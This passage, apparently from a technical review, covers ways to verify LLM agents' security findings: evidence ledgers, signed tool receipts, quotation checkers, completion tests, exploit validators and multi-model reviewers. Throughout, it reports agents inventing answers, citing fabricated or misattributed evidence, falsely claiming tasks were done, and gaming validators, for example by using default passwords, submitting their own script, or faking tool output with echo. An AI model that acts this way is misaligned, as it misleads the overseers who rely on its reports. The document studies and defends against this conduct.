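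A schema that allows honest answers doesn't ensure that models give them. When Usman added "insufficient evidence" to the enums and let the other fields be null, GPT-5.5 stopped inventing reactions entirely and Claude Opus 4.8 invented them in only 9% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still invented them in 90% of trials, and each of the nine open-weight models did in 60% to 100%. He then ran five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding that allowed the honest values at every step. None of the five used them for the reaction itself in any of about 200 trials.

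Barali and Paudel got better results with "N/A", which reduced the share of padded lists from 90% to 51% under an enforced minimum of three or five items. Their prompt also told models to use "N/A" when information was unavailable, and they tested some larger models. The two smallest models still padded more than 80% of their lists. This suggests that the option is worth adding but that a team needs to test whether its own model uses it.

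Instructions can't safely replace a good schema. In Usman's tests, telling models not to guess the mood cut invented answers from 39% to 4% when they replied in prose. But when they had to fill in required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of the six models, though he ran only ten trials for each.

| Design rule | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add a value for "insufficient evidence" or "N/A" | Yes | Works well for some strong models, partly or not at all for many others |
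| Let fields be null | Only together with such a value | No separate result |
| Set no minimum length for lists | Yes | Less padding |
| State that fewer items are fine | Yes | Removes the extra padding on average, but models miss 24% of true items instead of 17% |
| Reason first, format afterwards | Yes | Recovers most lost accuracy |
| Add rules across fields | Not in these studies | Unknown |
| Separate observation from inference | Not in these studies | Unknown |

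The tests used material such as social media posts, support tickets, emails and maths problems. Usman expects the same behaviour with code reviews and incident reports but hasn't shown it. His results give reason for caution, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a crowd's reactions in 90% of trials but never invented a customer's.

### A finding schema for regulated security work

Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose a much fuller schema for security teams at financial companies. These teams must be able to show regulators what they knew and who approved what. Each finding has 22 required fields:

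| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identity and origin | Finding, workflow and agent identifiers; active skill packs; time; entry point; related findings |
| Authority | Reference to the Security Context |
| Judgement | Type, severity, confidence, status, summary, detailed analysis |
| Support | Evidence, tool calls, document and graph queries, model version |
| Consequences | Recommended actions, level of human review, relevant regulations |
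| Other | Extension fields |

Where feasible, the evidence field holds references to material instead of copies. In the paper's example, an agent suspects that an email requesting a transfer of €184,000 impersonates a client. Its finding refers to the stored message, the alert and a profile of how the client normally writes. A reviewer can open the originals, and sensitive data doesn't spread into every report and log. This works only if the originals stay available and unchanged.

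The Security Context is a record that the system creates whenever work begins, for example when an alert arrives. It lists the organization, the user and their role, the data and tools they may use, and when that permission expires. The system rejects a finding if it doesn't fit the schema or if its reference no longer leads to a valid Security Context. These checks block unauthorized findings, but they don't establish that the email is fraudulent or that the cited message supports the claim.

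A schema can check that a confidence score is a number, but not whether it is calibrated. The email finding has medium severity and a confidence of 0.71, so an analyst must countersign it before the workflow continues. Fatouros and colleagues require calibrated scores, which means that about 71% of findings scored 0.71 should be true. If an agent overstates its confidence, a finding that needs human review may not get it.

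Fatouros and colleagues have written a plan for testing the design, with pass marks, but haven't carried it out. One pass mark requires at least 95% of findings to have non-empty fields for evidence, queries, tool calls, model version and confidence. An agent could meet it with false entries. A stricter one requires at least 90% of the claims in reports to be backed by evidence or a finding, as judged by a language model with spot checks.

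## Checking quotations, references and receipts by program

A schema can require a finding to name the log entry behind it, but this helps only if a program then opens that entry. Such a program doesn't need a language model. It can enforce four evidence requirements:

- A quotation must appear word for word in a stored tool output.
- A reference must lead to an item that exists.
- A number must match a logged value after rounding.
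- A tool call must have a receipt, a record that the agent could not have written itself.

These rules work well against fabrication. They do much less against real evidence that doesn't support the claim.

### A small checker

The checker below compares a finding with a ledger, the stored record of every tool call in the run. Each piece of evidence names a ledger entry and gives either a quotation or a time in seconds.

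```text
check(finding, ledger):
  for item in finding.evidence:
    entry = ledger.get(item.entry_id)
    if entry is missing:              return "no such entry"
    if entry.signature is not valid:  return "no valid receipt"
    if item has a quotation:
      if item.quotation not in entry.output:
                                      return "quotation not found"
    if item has a number:
      if round(entry.seconds, item.decimals) != item.number:
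                                      return "number differs"
  return "evidence exists"
```

In the web shop, the agent opened `orders/search.py` in entry 14 and sent its test request in entry 31. The checker handles the true finding and three false variants as follows.

| Evidence in the finding | What the ledger contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Line 88 from entry 14; 5.2 seconds from entry 31 | The exact line; a request to the order search that took 5.214 seconds | Evidence exists |
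| 5.2 seconds from entry 31 | Only 30 entries | No such entry |
| Line 88 with `user` in place of `name` | The line with `name` | Quotation not found |
| 5.2 seconds from entry 22 | A request to the login page of the old test copy that took 5.2 seconds | Evidence exists |

The last variant, misattribution, passes the check. To catch it, the checker must also compare the address in the entry with the address in the finding. It needs the full address, including the server's name, because the test copy may use the same page names as the real shop.

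A quotation check should require a whole line or a minimum length, because a one-word quotation such as "name" will match almost any file. The ledger must keep the raw output, because a summary may drop or change the quoted words. Ignoring differences in spacing is harmless, but looser matching could accept a quotation that has lost the word "not".

A program can apply the same kind of lookup before a tool runs. According to *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026), a safe call must name a tool that exists and use only arguments that the tool declares.

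### Receipts that the agent can't write

A ledger is poor evidence if the agent can edit it. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS in which software outside the model runs each tool and signs a receipt. The signature is an HMAC, a code that a program computes from a message and a secret key:

signature = HMAC(key, receipt number | tool name | hash of input | hash of output | time)

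A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt number but not the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened.

The receipt also lists facts that the software extracted from the output, such as the number of results. Basu writes that changing this number would invalidate the signature, but the formula for the signature doesn't include the number. A checker can still verify the number by extracting it again from a saved output that matches the signed hash.

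In NabaOS, the model labels each claim in its reply as direct tool output, an inference, a report from an outside source or a statement that nothing was found. The checker treats each type differently. It compares the number in "you have three emails from Alice" with the receipt, but for an inference such as "Alice seems worried", it can check only that emails from Alice exist.

Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial replies, 1,200 of which contained a deliberately inserted error. The system flagged 4% of the correct replies.

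| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| Source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

These figures are approximate at best. Each type had 200 cases, so the overall rate should be the average of the rates for each type, 87%, but Basu reports 91%. The checker was also built to find the types of error that were inserted, and real errors may be subtler.

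Agents also report actions, such as having sent an email or changed a file. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) places a program between the agent and its tools. The program signs a receipt for each call and records whether the call succeeded, failed, crashed or never ran. Each log entry depends on the previous ones, so later changes to the log are detectable. In tests, the software rejected all 200 altered receipts and correctly classified all 40 calls.

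Matching receipts to ordinary prose was harder. A small language model looks for sentences that claim a completed action, and a program then searches for a successful call with the same kind of action and the same target. This method gave the right verdict on 93% of 250 prepared cases. On 60 replies from live runs, it caught 25 of the 26 unsupported ones but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones. Six of these false alarms involved tool names that the program didn't recognise, and seven involved honest reports of failed attempts.

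The receipts did help. Without them, the same detector flagged 24 of the 34 sound replies and caught no more of the unsupported ones.

A valid receipt proves only what a tool returned. If a faulty tool reports success, the receipt will record that false success. Maxwell also warns that the log is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, such as direct access to a shell. Even if the shell is logged, an agent could defeat a quotation check by running `echo "response after 5.2 seconds"` and quoting the printed sentence as genuine tool output. A checker should therefore accept a response time only from the tool that sends and times requests.

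### How well agents cite evidence

*Holmes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a quotation rule to denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic to make it unavailable. Its agent, also called Holmes, works in three stages to save money. Simple traffic counters run all the time. When they show something unusual, the system samples packets, the small units in which data travels, to identify the likely victim and the main type of traffic. The third stage, which runs only after the first two, extracts an evidence pack for a language model to read.

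The evidence pack is a short text with statistics about the packets and readable excerpts from their contents. The model's instructions include these rules:

- Use only the evidence pack.
- Include a verbatim quotation from the pack in each of the two to six pieces of key evidence.
- Answer "Unknown" if the structure of the traffic is unclear.
- Return only JSON with the specified fields, including a confidence between 0 and 1.

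If the JSON is invalid, a program sends the errors back for correction. The quotation rule is only an instruction in the prompt, and the researchers describe no program that looks up the quotations.

The researchers tested Holmes with OpenPangu-7B, a small model, on seven kinds of recorded attack from a public dataset and three kinds of flood they generated with scripts. They list ten incidents from one 15-minute run, and Holmes named the attack correctly in six. Its average confidence was 0.87 when it was right and 0.92 when it was wrong. They chose these incidents as representative, so six out of ten isn't a reliable estimate of accuracy.

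In one error, the attacker sent a flood of ACK packets, which normally acknowledge received data. The evidence pack showed that about 98% of the packets were ACK packets, but Holmes reported a flood of SYN packets, which open new connections, with a confidence of 0.95. If Holmes had quoted the 98% figure, the quotation would have passed a substring check even though it contradicted the conclusion. Two of the other errors were milder, since Holmes recognised the general type of attack but not the specific one.

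Chen, Zhang and colleagues say that the quotation rule significantly reduces hallucination, but they don't compare results with and without it. Their results do support a more modest claim, that a person can see from the evidence pack where the model went wrong.

In *DiagChain*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) measured citation more directly. They gave agents logs from 23 attack scenarios, each at three levels of noise, and asked them to reconstruct what the attacker did and in what order. They divided the logs into numbered cards and required every step in the reconstruction to cite the cards that supported it. A program deleted citations to cards the agent had never retrieved, along with any step left without evidence.

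The researchers compared the citations with a reference answer, using a score called F1. If P is the set of cards that the agent cites for a step and G is the set in the reference answer, then

F1 = 2 × (number of cards in both P and G) / (number in P + number in G)

For example, an agent that cites four cards, including both correct ones, scores 2 × 2 / (4 + 2) = 0.67. Average scores ranged from 0.16 for Qwen-3-32b on short attacks in the noisiest logs to 0.92 for GPT-5.5 on medium-length attacks in clean logs. These averages somewhat overstate the agents' accuracy because they leave out steps where no citation matches the reference answer.

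Agents often found the right evidence and then failed to cite it:

| Model | Relevant evidence found | Relevant evidence cited in a step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 61.9% |
| Llama4-17b-Scout | 72.0% | 34.1% |
| Qwen-3-32b | 69.9% | 40.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.1% | 59.8% |

A checker that only looks up citations can't detect this loss, because everything that remains in the report is real.

Liu and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 on 12 cases. The share of relevant evidence that the agent found but left out fell from 31% with search alone to 5% when the agent also kept a structured draft and software checked each step for support. The F1 score rose only from 0.57 to 0.61. Because they changed several things at once, the improvement can't be attributed to the support checks alone.

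### Blocking false claims that a task is done

A program can't check a claim that a task is finished against a single log entry. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) handles such claims by having a model turn the goal into a series of steps, each with a test that a program can run. The agent can declare the task done only after every test has passed.

Deng proves that such a system never falsely reports success if three conditions hold:

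1. A test passes only if the condition it checks is true.
2. The software offers no way to declare success without running the tests.
3. The tested conditions c₁ to cₙ together imply the goal G, or c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ ⇒ G.

The proof is that passing every test establishes all the conditions, which together imply the goal. The weak point is the third condition, because a language model writes the plan. Suppose the goal is to fix the shop's SQL injection flaw, and the only test is that the existing test suite passes. If the suite doesn't test for that attack, the agent can honestly pass and still leave the flaw unfixed.

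In an early trial, one goal required a file called `hello.py` with tests, but a weak model wrote a plan that named the file `hellopy.py` and left out the tests. The agent passed every check in the plan and declared the task done.

Deng added a 61-line script that compares the plan with the goal before work starts. It blocks the run if the goal names a Python file that the plan doesn't mention, if the goal requires tests and the plan has none, or if the goal involves rejecting bad input and the plan has no related words. This catches `hellopy.py`, but the check is shallow. The published code also searches the plan's descriptions, so a file mentioned there can pass even if the plan has no test for it. The word "assert" anywhere in the plan satisfies the rule about bad input.

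In a second version, another model reads the goal and the plan and answers "PASS" or "FAIL" with a reason. It can't run anything. In one case it noticed that a plan for a thread-safe counter never tested thread safety, which the script had missed. With the weak model and neither check, the system finished two of seven tasks correctly and falsely claimed success on three. With either check, it made no false claims but finished no tasks.

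The main test used the script followed by the model. It had 20 small programming tasks and 50 real bug repairs from SWE-bench Lite, a public benchmark. Three models attempted each task five times, which gave 1,050 runs per system. Deng compared Goal-Autopilot with Reflexion, in which an agent reviews its own failures and tries again, and StateFlow, which also works through a series of steps but doesn't require tests to pass. He counts a fabrication whenever a system reports a task as done and hidden tests then fail, so the figures include honest mistakes.

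| System | Correctly declared done | Falsely declared done | Precision of "done" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Autopilot | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Reflexion | 92 | 85 | 52% |
| StateFlow | 293 | 263 | 53% |

Deng's summary lists 85 correct runs for Goal-Autopilot, but with that figure his categories add up to 1,055 runs, five more than the total. A figure of 80 fits both the total and his separate results for the two groups of tasks.

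Goal-Autopilot made far fewer false claims, but it also stopped without claiming success in 928 runs. In 866 of these, the plan check blocked the run before the agent did any work. Deng credits the required tests for the low number of fabrications, but the agent had no chance to fabricate anything in those 866 runs. Of the 184 runs that got past the plan check, 10 (about 5%) ended in a false claim.

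Goal-Autopilot fixed none of the real bugs in 750 runs, and all five of its claims of success were false. On the small tasks, its rate of false claims was 1.7%, compared with 3.3% for StateFlow, a difference that could be due to chance.

It is unclear how much useful work the plan check stopped in the main test. In a smaller trial, it blocked 7 of 35 runs that would otherwise have produced correct work. Bug reports may make such blocks more common, because they often include error messages that name many Python files, and the script requires the plan to mention every one.

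### When real evidence doesn't support the claim

Looking up an entry can establish that evidence exists, but whether the evidence supports the claim depends on what the claim means and what else has to be true. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers on security agents, makes the related point that completing a task doesn't show that an agent used its evidence faithfully. The shop has three examples of findings that pass every check in the pseudocode.

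An accurate quotation may not prove the agent's claim. Suppose the agent quotes line 88 exactly and concludes that any visitor can run SQL, but another function removes quotation marks from the name before it reaches that line. The quotation shows how the program builds the command, but not that an attacker can control it. Scoring each condition of the claim separately, as Ding and colleagues propose, could reveal the missing evidence, though someone would still have to judge whether each quotation establishes its condition.

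**An agent can cite a real number from the wrong run.** Comparing addresses catches the 5.2 seconds from the old test copy. It doesn't help if the agent sent an ordinary request to the correct page at a busy moment and cites that response time. The checker must also confirm that the request contained the command to wait. In general, the finding and the ledger must both include every detail that distinguishes the right run from the others.

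An agent can cite accurate evidence but leave out contrary results. For example, it might send the same test request ten times, get nine responses in 0.1 seconds each and one in 5.2, and report only the slow one. The receipt, address and number would all be correct. With a complete ledger, a checker can catch this by listing every request to that page and requiring the agent to explain the ones it didn't cite. Basu designed his ledger to show such uncited calls, but none of the six error types in his test involved leaving evidence out.

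Evidence can also be real, relevant and complete but in the wrong order. In one *DiagChain* case, GPT-5.5 reconstructed a nine-step email fraud. It found all nine relevant cards and cited each one once, so the support check passed. However, it placed a password-guessing attempt before two suspicious logins that precede it in the reference answer.

Some checks for support do have test results:

| Check | Test | Result |
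|---|---|---|
| Does a successful call match the claimed action and target? (Maxwell) | 60 live replies | Caught 25 of 26 unsupported replies; flagged 13 of 34 sound ones |
| Does the agent present an inference as tool output? (Basu) | 200 inserted errors | Caught 82% |
| Do the cited cards match a reference answer? (Liu and colleagues) | 69 cases | Average F1 from 0.16 to 0.92, depending on the model and logs |
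| Does the plan cover the goal? (Deng) | 35 trial runs | No false claims of success; 7 runs wrongly blocked |

Basu's check relies partly on the model to label its own inferences as inferences. Liu and colleagues' comparison needs a reference answer, which a team investigating a new attack doesn't have.

Maxwell also tested a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another. On the 250 prepared cases, it caught only 30 of the 122 unsupported replies and wrongly flagged 26 of the 128 sound ones. It did better on the live replies, catching 14 of the 26 unsupported ones with no false alarms. Mistral-NeMo, a larger general-purpose model given the same tool records, caught all 26 but wrongly flagged 12 of the 34 sound replies, about as many as Maxwell's own system flagged.

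## Confirming a finding by running it

A receipt can prove that a request took 5.2 seconds, but not why. A validator can find out by sending the request again and checking whether the claimed consequence, such as a leaked secret, a delay or a crash, happens.

### Planted secrets

Dolan-Gavitt described several validators in his 2025 Black Hat talk. He works at XBOW, which builds AI agents for security testing, so the talk is a vendor's account of its own product. He said that simply asking a language model whether a vulnerability is real produces a very high rate of false alarms. His team instead asks the agent for a specific kind of evidence, which ordinary code then checks.

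One kind of evidence is a planted secret. Before the test, the team hides a long random string where an attacker shouldn't be able to read it, such as a file on the server, a database row or another user's private profile. An agent that returns the string must have reached it, because a standard random identifier has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, too many to guess. In the web shop, the string could be in a table that the order search never displays. An agent that only claimed to have run SQL couldn't return the string. A secret file would also expose the agent that read the password file on its own machine, since only the server has the secret.

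Recovering the secret shows that the agent got in, but not how. Dolan-Gavitt's team had to change the default passwords on its test applications because agents were "solving" many of them by logging in as the administrator.

Testers can't plant secrets on a site they don't control, so they need effects visible from outside. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, the agent submits a web address. The validator opens it in an automated browser and checks that a message box appears on the right site. Agents found loopholes in this check. In one version, the team had forgotten to restrict the type of address, and an agent submitted one containing its own script, which made the message box appear without any flaw in the site.

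### The timing check

To confirm an SQL injection without a planted secret, the validator can replay two requests from the agent, which should make the database wait 1 and 5 seconds, and time both itself. If the page's ordinary work takes b₁ seconds for one request and b₂ for the other, then

difference = (b₂ + 5) − (b₁ + 1) = 4 + (b₂ − b₁)

The ordinary work takes about the same time in both cases, so it cancels out and leaves roughly 4 seconds. Suppose instead that the shop has no flaw. The agent's 5.2 seconds could then have several origins, and the replay exposes all of them:

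| Origin of the 5.2 seconds | Times in the replay | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invented it | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 |
| It came from the old test copy | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 |
| The page is slow for everyone | 5.2 and 5.2 | 0 |

This is stronger evidence than a transcript because the validator controls where the requests go, measures the time itself and compares two cases that should differ only in the requested delay. A transcript contains only what the agent chose to try, often without a comparison.

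But the two ordinary response times aren't always equal. Dolan-Gavitt doesn't say in his slides how often his validator repeats the timing. For a different attack, on stored copies of web pages, the validator first sends the normal request ten times and discards responses that vary.

Timing tests also need to be repeated, because random delays can change the result. Suppose one response in ten is randomly 4 seconds late, and the validator accepts any difference of at least 3.5 seconds. A page without the flaw passes when only the second response is late, which happens in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of pairs, and a page with the flaw fails when only the first is late, which is equally likely.

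| Rule | Page without the flaw passes | Page with the flaw passes |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 9% | 91% |
| All of three pairs | 0.07% | 75% |
| At least three of five pairs | 0.6% | 99.4% |

In the program from the first section, with 9,980 sound places, testing a single pair at each would produce about 900 false alarms. Requiring three successes in a row nearly eliminates them but misses a quarter of the real flaws. Requiring at least three successes out of five produces few false alarms and misses few real flaws. These figures assume that delays are independent. A backup could slow the server for several minutes, so the validator should also vary the order of the requests and spread them out.

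Even a perfect measurement shows only that the input controls the delay. A page designed to wait as long as its visitor asks would also pass.

### What the validators found

Dolan-Gavitt's team tested its approach on Docker Hub, a site where developers share ready-to-run software. The team selected realistic web applications from about 25 million repositories and planted secrets in them. It then had agents attack each application 100 times for each of several types of flaw.

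The team reported 174 vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers and had a backlog of about 650 more. Of the 174, 22 had received CVE numbers, the identifiers used in official vulnerability records. The slides list another 154 as pending, but that would bring the total to 176.

The talk has "zero false positives" in its title, but the slides give no measured false-positive rate. They include a warning about "somewhat higher" rates for validators that check for flaws such as SQL injection without using planted secrets. A CVE number is also weak confirmation of a finding, as the SQLite records show, and a pending CVE number is no confirmation at all.

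The results provide little evidence about the timing check in particular, because only one of the reported vulnerabilities (0.6%) was an SQL injection. About half were cross-site scripting. The results do show that validators can support a search on this scale, and that work then accumulates at other stages. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was tracking down maintainers and sending reports.

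### Memory errors and the AI Cyber Challenge

Many flaws in C programs involve memory. A program may write past the end of a block of memory, or use a block it has already released. One of the false SQLite records claimed the second kind of flaw. A program with such a flaw often keeps running with no visible problem, so a test that doesn't crash it is weak evidence that the flaw is absent.

A memory-error detector, also called a sanitizer, adds code to the program to track which memory is in use and check each access. If an access is forbidden, the program stops and prints where it happened. This result doesn't depend on the agent's report, but the detector checks only the code that the test input reaches, and it doesn't detect SQL injection.

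The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, relied on this kind of proof. *Direction for Detection* (2024) reports that the organisers used sanitizers to confirm that an input had triggered a flaw. To score for a discovery, a system had to submit an input that triggered the flaw through the given harness, a small program that passes inputs to the code under test.

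Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final of August 2025. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The scored part had 48 tasks based on real C and Java software, with 63 known vulnerabilities. The organisers wrote most of these themselves, so that models couldn't recall them from training data. The scores reflect how much work each kind of submission saves a developer:

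| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Repair that works and keeps the program functional | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on another tool's alert | 0.5 to 1 |
| Grouping of everything about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

A multiplier then reduced the score for inaccurate submissions. If r is the share of accurate submissions, the published examples fit the formula

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

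A system with 50% accuracy lost 6% of its points, and one with 40% lost 13%. The penalty is mild, but a program can reject a useless input quickly. A volunteer reading the same submissions as prose would spend far more time on each mistake.

Team Atlanta won, ahead of the security companies Trail of Bits and Theori. Five teams produced their proofs using both language models and fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. The two teams that relied on fuzzing alone for their proofs finished last. This is weak evidence at best that language models helped, because there were only seven teams and repairs were worth more than proofs.

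Requiring execution also had drawbacks in the competition. In the semifinal, a team could score for repairing a flaw only if it had its own proof of that flaw, which penalised systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. For the final, the organisers tested each repair against every team's proofs. They also excluded five projects from scoring because the projects had no harness.

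### Agents that build proofs

A proof of concept is less convincing when the agent that wrote it also decides whether it worked. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *AnyPoC* that agents are biased towards success and sometimes finish without having run their proof correctly. In their system, one agent checks the facts in a bug report, another writes and runs a proof, and a third runs it again and examines the evidence. The system rejected 9.7 times as many false reports as general coding agents such as Claude Code did. It helped to find 121 new bugs from more than 2,000 unreliable reports on programs such as Firefox and SQLite, and developers had confirmed 108 of those bugs.

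The third agent is still a language model. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) leaves the decision to an "effect oracle", a program that plants secrets in a web application and compares them with what the agent submits. The agent works on one computer, and the application and the oracle run on another. The oracle can check for eight effects, including reading a protected file, changing a database row and gaining administrator rights. If the agent claims it can run code on the server, the server itself must contact a listener that the agent's computer can't reach.

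One of the published proofs shows why this separation matters. The script the agent wrote treats any reply as a success unless it contains one particular error message, so it would count a moved or broken page as a successful attack. The listener provided the actual confirmation.

Oke and colleagues also let agents judge their own attacks on a public set of artificial flaws. Precision was 42% for the full system and 19% for a simpler agent with the same tools. With the oracle, precision was 100% "by construction", because the system reports only what the oracle has confirmed.

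On 25 published vulnerabilities in real web applications, the number of confirmed attacks depended on what the agents knew:

| Information besides the source code and running application | Confirmed |
|---|---|
| Type of flaw, affected component and intended effect | 10 of 25 |
| None | 4 of 25 |
| Findings from a conventional code scanner | 3 of 25 |

The researchers ran each case only once, so the difference between three and four isn't meaningful. The gap between four and ten suggests that finding the right place was a major obstacle. In one application, an agent without a hint found the vulnerable code but assumed that a safeguard elsewhere in the program protected it. With the hint, the system built a working proof.

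*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes InfraScope, a system that looks for new flaws resembling published ones in software for training and running AI models. One agent searches the code for candidates. Another checks each candidate by reading the code and, where it can set up the software safely, running a proof in an isolated container.

Across 20 projects, InfraScope reported 31 candidates, and the researchers judged 24 of them (77%) to be real. The system didn't have to run a proof in every case, so the 24 may include findings without a working one. Claude Code, starting from the same published flaws, reported 64 candidates, of which 25 were real. InfraScope had far fewer false alarms, but it also searched differently, so the difference can't be credited to execution alone. Maintainers had acknowledged 11 of InfraScope's findings across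 the 20 projects and a separate case study.

### When a successful run misleads

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a proof of concept meant to show that wolfSSL, a cryptographic library, leaked secret information. The test computed a nonce, a number meant to be used only once, and then detected its own computation instead of a leak from the library. Running it again would have given the same false confirmation. Agarwal added a rule that a proof must measure the target's behaviour, not traces left by the proof itself.

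Test programs can also leave out the target. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports that language models sometimes write a fake version of the target function, which lets the test program compile. A simple automated check can catch this by rejecting any test program that defines a function with the target's name.

A control run catches a wider range of such errors. The tester runs the same proof on a version of the software that can't have the flaw, such as one with the suspect code removed. The wolfSSL test would still have reported a leak in that version, which would have exposed the error. Some tasks in the AI Cyber Challenge included a similar comparison. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that in these tasks a system received a recent change to a program, and the flaw had to appear only after that change.

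A control run doesn't help when the crash is real but the test caused it by breaking the library's rules. For example, a harness might pass a function the address of memory that doesn't exist. *CKGFuzzer* (2024), a system that generates harnesses, produced 199 distinct crashes and attributed 168 to such misuse. Its developers checked a tenth of those by hand and agreed every time. But unclear cases also counted as misuse, so the 168 may include some real flaws. Sheng (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, puts the share of false crash reports from faulty harnesses at up to 94%.

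These crashes depend on invented preconditions that the test code sets up. They matter for security only if an attacker can make a real program call the library in the same way.

Dong and colleagues saw the same problem in cases that involved no crash. In most of InfraScope's seven false alarms, the code did run but gave an attacker no new capability. One concerned a notebook feature in IsaacSim, a robot simulator. The feature runs whatever code its user enters, and the user is normally authorised to run code there. A validator can recognise such a false alarm only if someone has told it who the attacker is and what that person is already allowed to do.

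### True flaws without a proof

Strictly requiring proof means discarding real flaws. Zhao and colleagues assume that a report with a valid proof is valid, but that a valid report may have no proof. Their system therefore gives the same empty answer whether the report is false or the system can't build a test for it.

Agarwal's agents unanimously rejected a flaw in lcms2, a library that manages colours in images, because the smallest known input that triggered it was 174 MB and they saw no plausible way to deliver it to a victim. He then had another agent search for a smaller input, and it found one of 4.8 KB. The flaw now has a CVE number. Execution did help elsewhere in the same project, where a single test disproved a finding about the OpenSSL library that dozens of agents had endorsed.

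The experiment by Oke and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many real vulnerabilities a strict rule could discard. All 25 vulnerabilities were real. Even in the easiest condition, where the agents knew where to look, rejecting every finding without a confirmed attack would have discarded 15 of them. The rule would discard fewer with better agents, but the researchers had also chosen only vulnerabilities whose effects their oracle could observe.

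The loss is also greater for some types of flaw than for others. The oracle can't confirm cross-site scripting or denial of service. Dolan-Gavitt says errors in an application's own business rules are inherently hard to validate, because the program may do nothing that looks wrong in general. A team that accepts only confirmed findings will therefore see few flaws of these types, even if they are common.

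Within one type, the team can choose how strict to be. Dolan-Gavitt compares two ways to confirm that an attacker can read files on a server:

- The agent submits a request that returns the server's password file. This accepts more real flaws but also more false alarms, since a page could contain a sample of such a file.
- The agent submits a script that returns any file the validator names. This is much harder to fake, but it rejects a real flaw that exposes only some files.

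The right choice depends on how the report will be used. If it goes straight to a volunteer, as in bounty programmes that demand a proof of concept, the strict test saves that person's time. For a company examining its own product, missing a flaw may be worse than spending an hour on checking. The "not verified" status that Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend partly avoids this trade-off, because people can deal with the confirmed findings first.

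### Re-running research

Re-execution also works for research agents if they supply something to run. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carry out five studies on questions it chose itself. Most used satellite data to study land, for example to map small wetlands. The agent had to commit its plans before the experiments, keep its records and supply one command that regenerates every reported number, table and figure.

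A second agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, then reviewed each first draft. It ran the command on a copy of the records, compared the results with the plans and searched for earlier work. It reproduced the reported numbers in all five drafts. The required command probably helped, since it made copying errors unlikely.

The reviewer nevertheless recommended major revisions for four of the five drafts. It made 40 criticisms, one of them critical, and the most important concerned interpretation:

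| Topic of the study | Main problem in the draft |
|---|---|
| Changes in tree cover | The correction under test had little to correct, so finding no effect was predictable |
| Heat forecasts for several places | Much of the result followed from the mathematics of the method |
| Diversity of Swiss crops | The same database supplied both the truth and the labels for checking it |
| Small wetlands | The abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions with different results |
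| Matching similar wetlands | Control data produced changes as large as the real data did |

The last case is the one the reviewer rated critical. The agent was testing whether embeddings, numerical summaries of satellite images, help to identify wetlands with similar water levels through the year. Its planned control runs used shuffled embeddings, which contain no useful information about a particular place. The shuffled embeddings changed the results about as much as the real ones did, so the agent's conclusion was wrong even though every number was reproducible. The agent had written a rule for qualifying its claim in such a case but did not apply it in the abstract.

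The research agent accepted 29 of the 40 criticisms fully and 11 partly. After the review, it rewrote the wetland paper to state that the study had not established a benefit from the embeddings.

Five studies from one system are a small sample, and no human expert checked whether the reviewer's criticisms were right or complete. The re-run made no new calls to AI services, so it tested the calculations on stored data rather than repeating the whole study. Running the code again would also reproduce any mistakes in it.

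## Using other models to check a finding

Running a proof can't settle every finding. Some real flaws have no visible effect, and nobody has yet managed to trigger others. For these, a team can ask another model for its judgement, or ask the same model again. This costs little and works for any claim that someone can put into words. For the web shop's SQL injection, the options look like this:

| Check | What happens |
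|---|---|
| Repeated run | The same agent searches the shop again from the start |
| Judge | A model reads the finished report and decides whether it is correct |
| Refuter | A model must try to show that the finding is false |
| Claim-only reviewer | A model gets the claim and the code, but not the first agent's argument |
| Reviewer from another family | A model from a different developer examines the finding |

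A team can combine these methods, for example by using a refuter from another model family that sees only the claim. How much a combination helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

### Why shared errors matter

Suppose three reviewers each pass 20% of false findings, and a team accepts a finding only if all three pass it. If their mistakes are independent, the share of false findings that gets through is

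0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose that 10% of false findings fool all three reviewers, and that each of the rest fools each reviewer independently with a probability of one in nine. A single reviewer still passes 20%, because

0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2

But the share that passes all three is now

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101, or 10.1%

Testing the reviewers one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference. It appears only when the team combines their verdicts:

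| A finding is accepted if | False findings accepted, independent errors | False findings accepted, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer passes it | 20% | 20% |
| At least two of three pass it | 10.4% | 13.1% |
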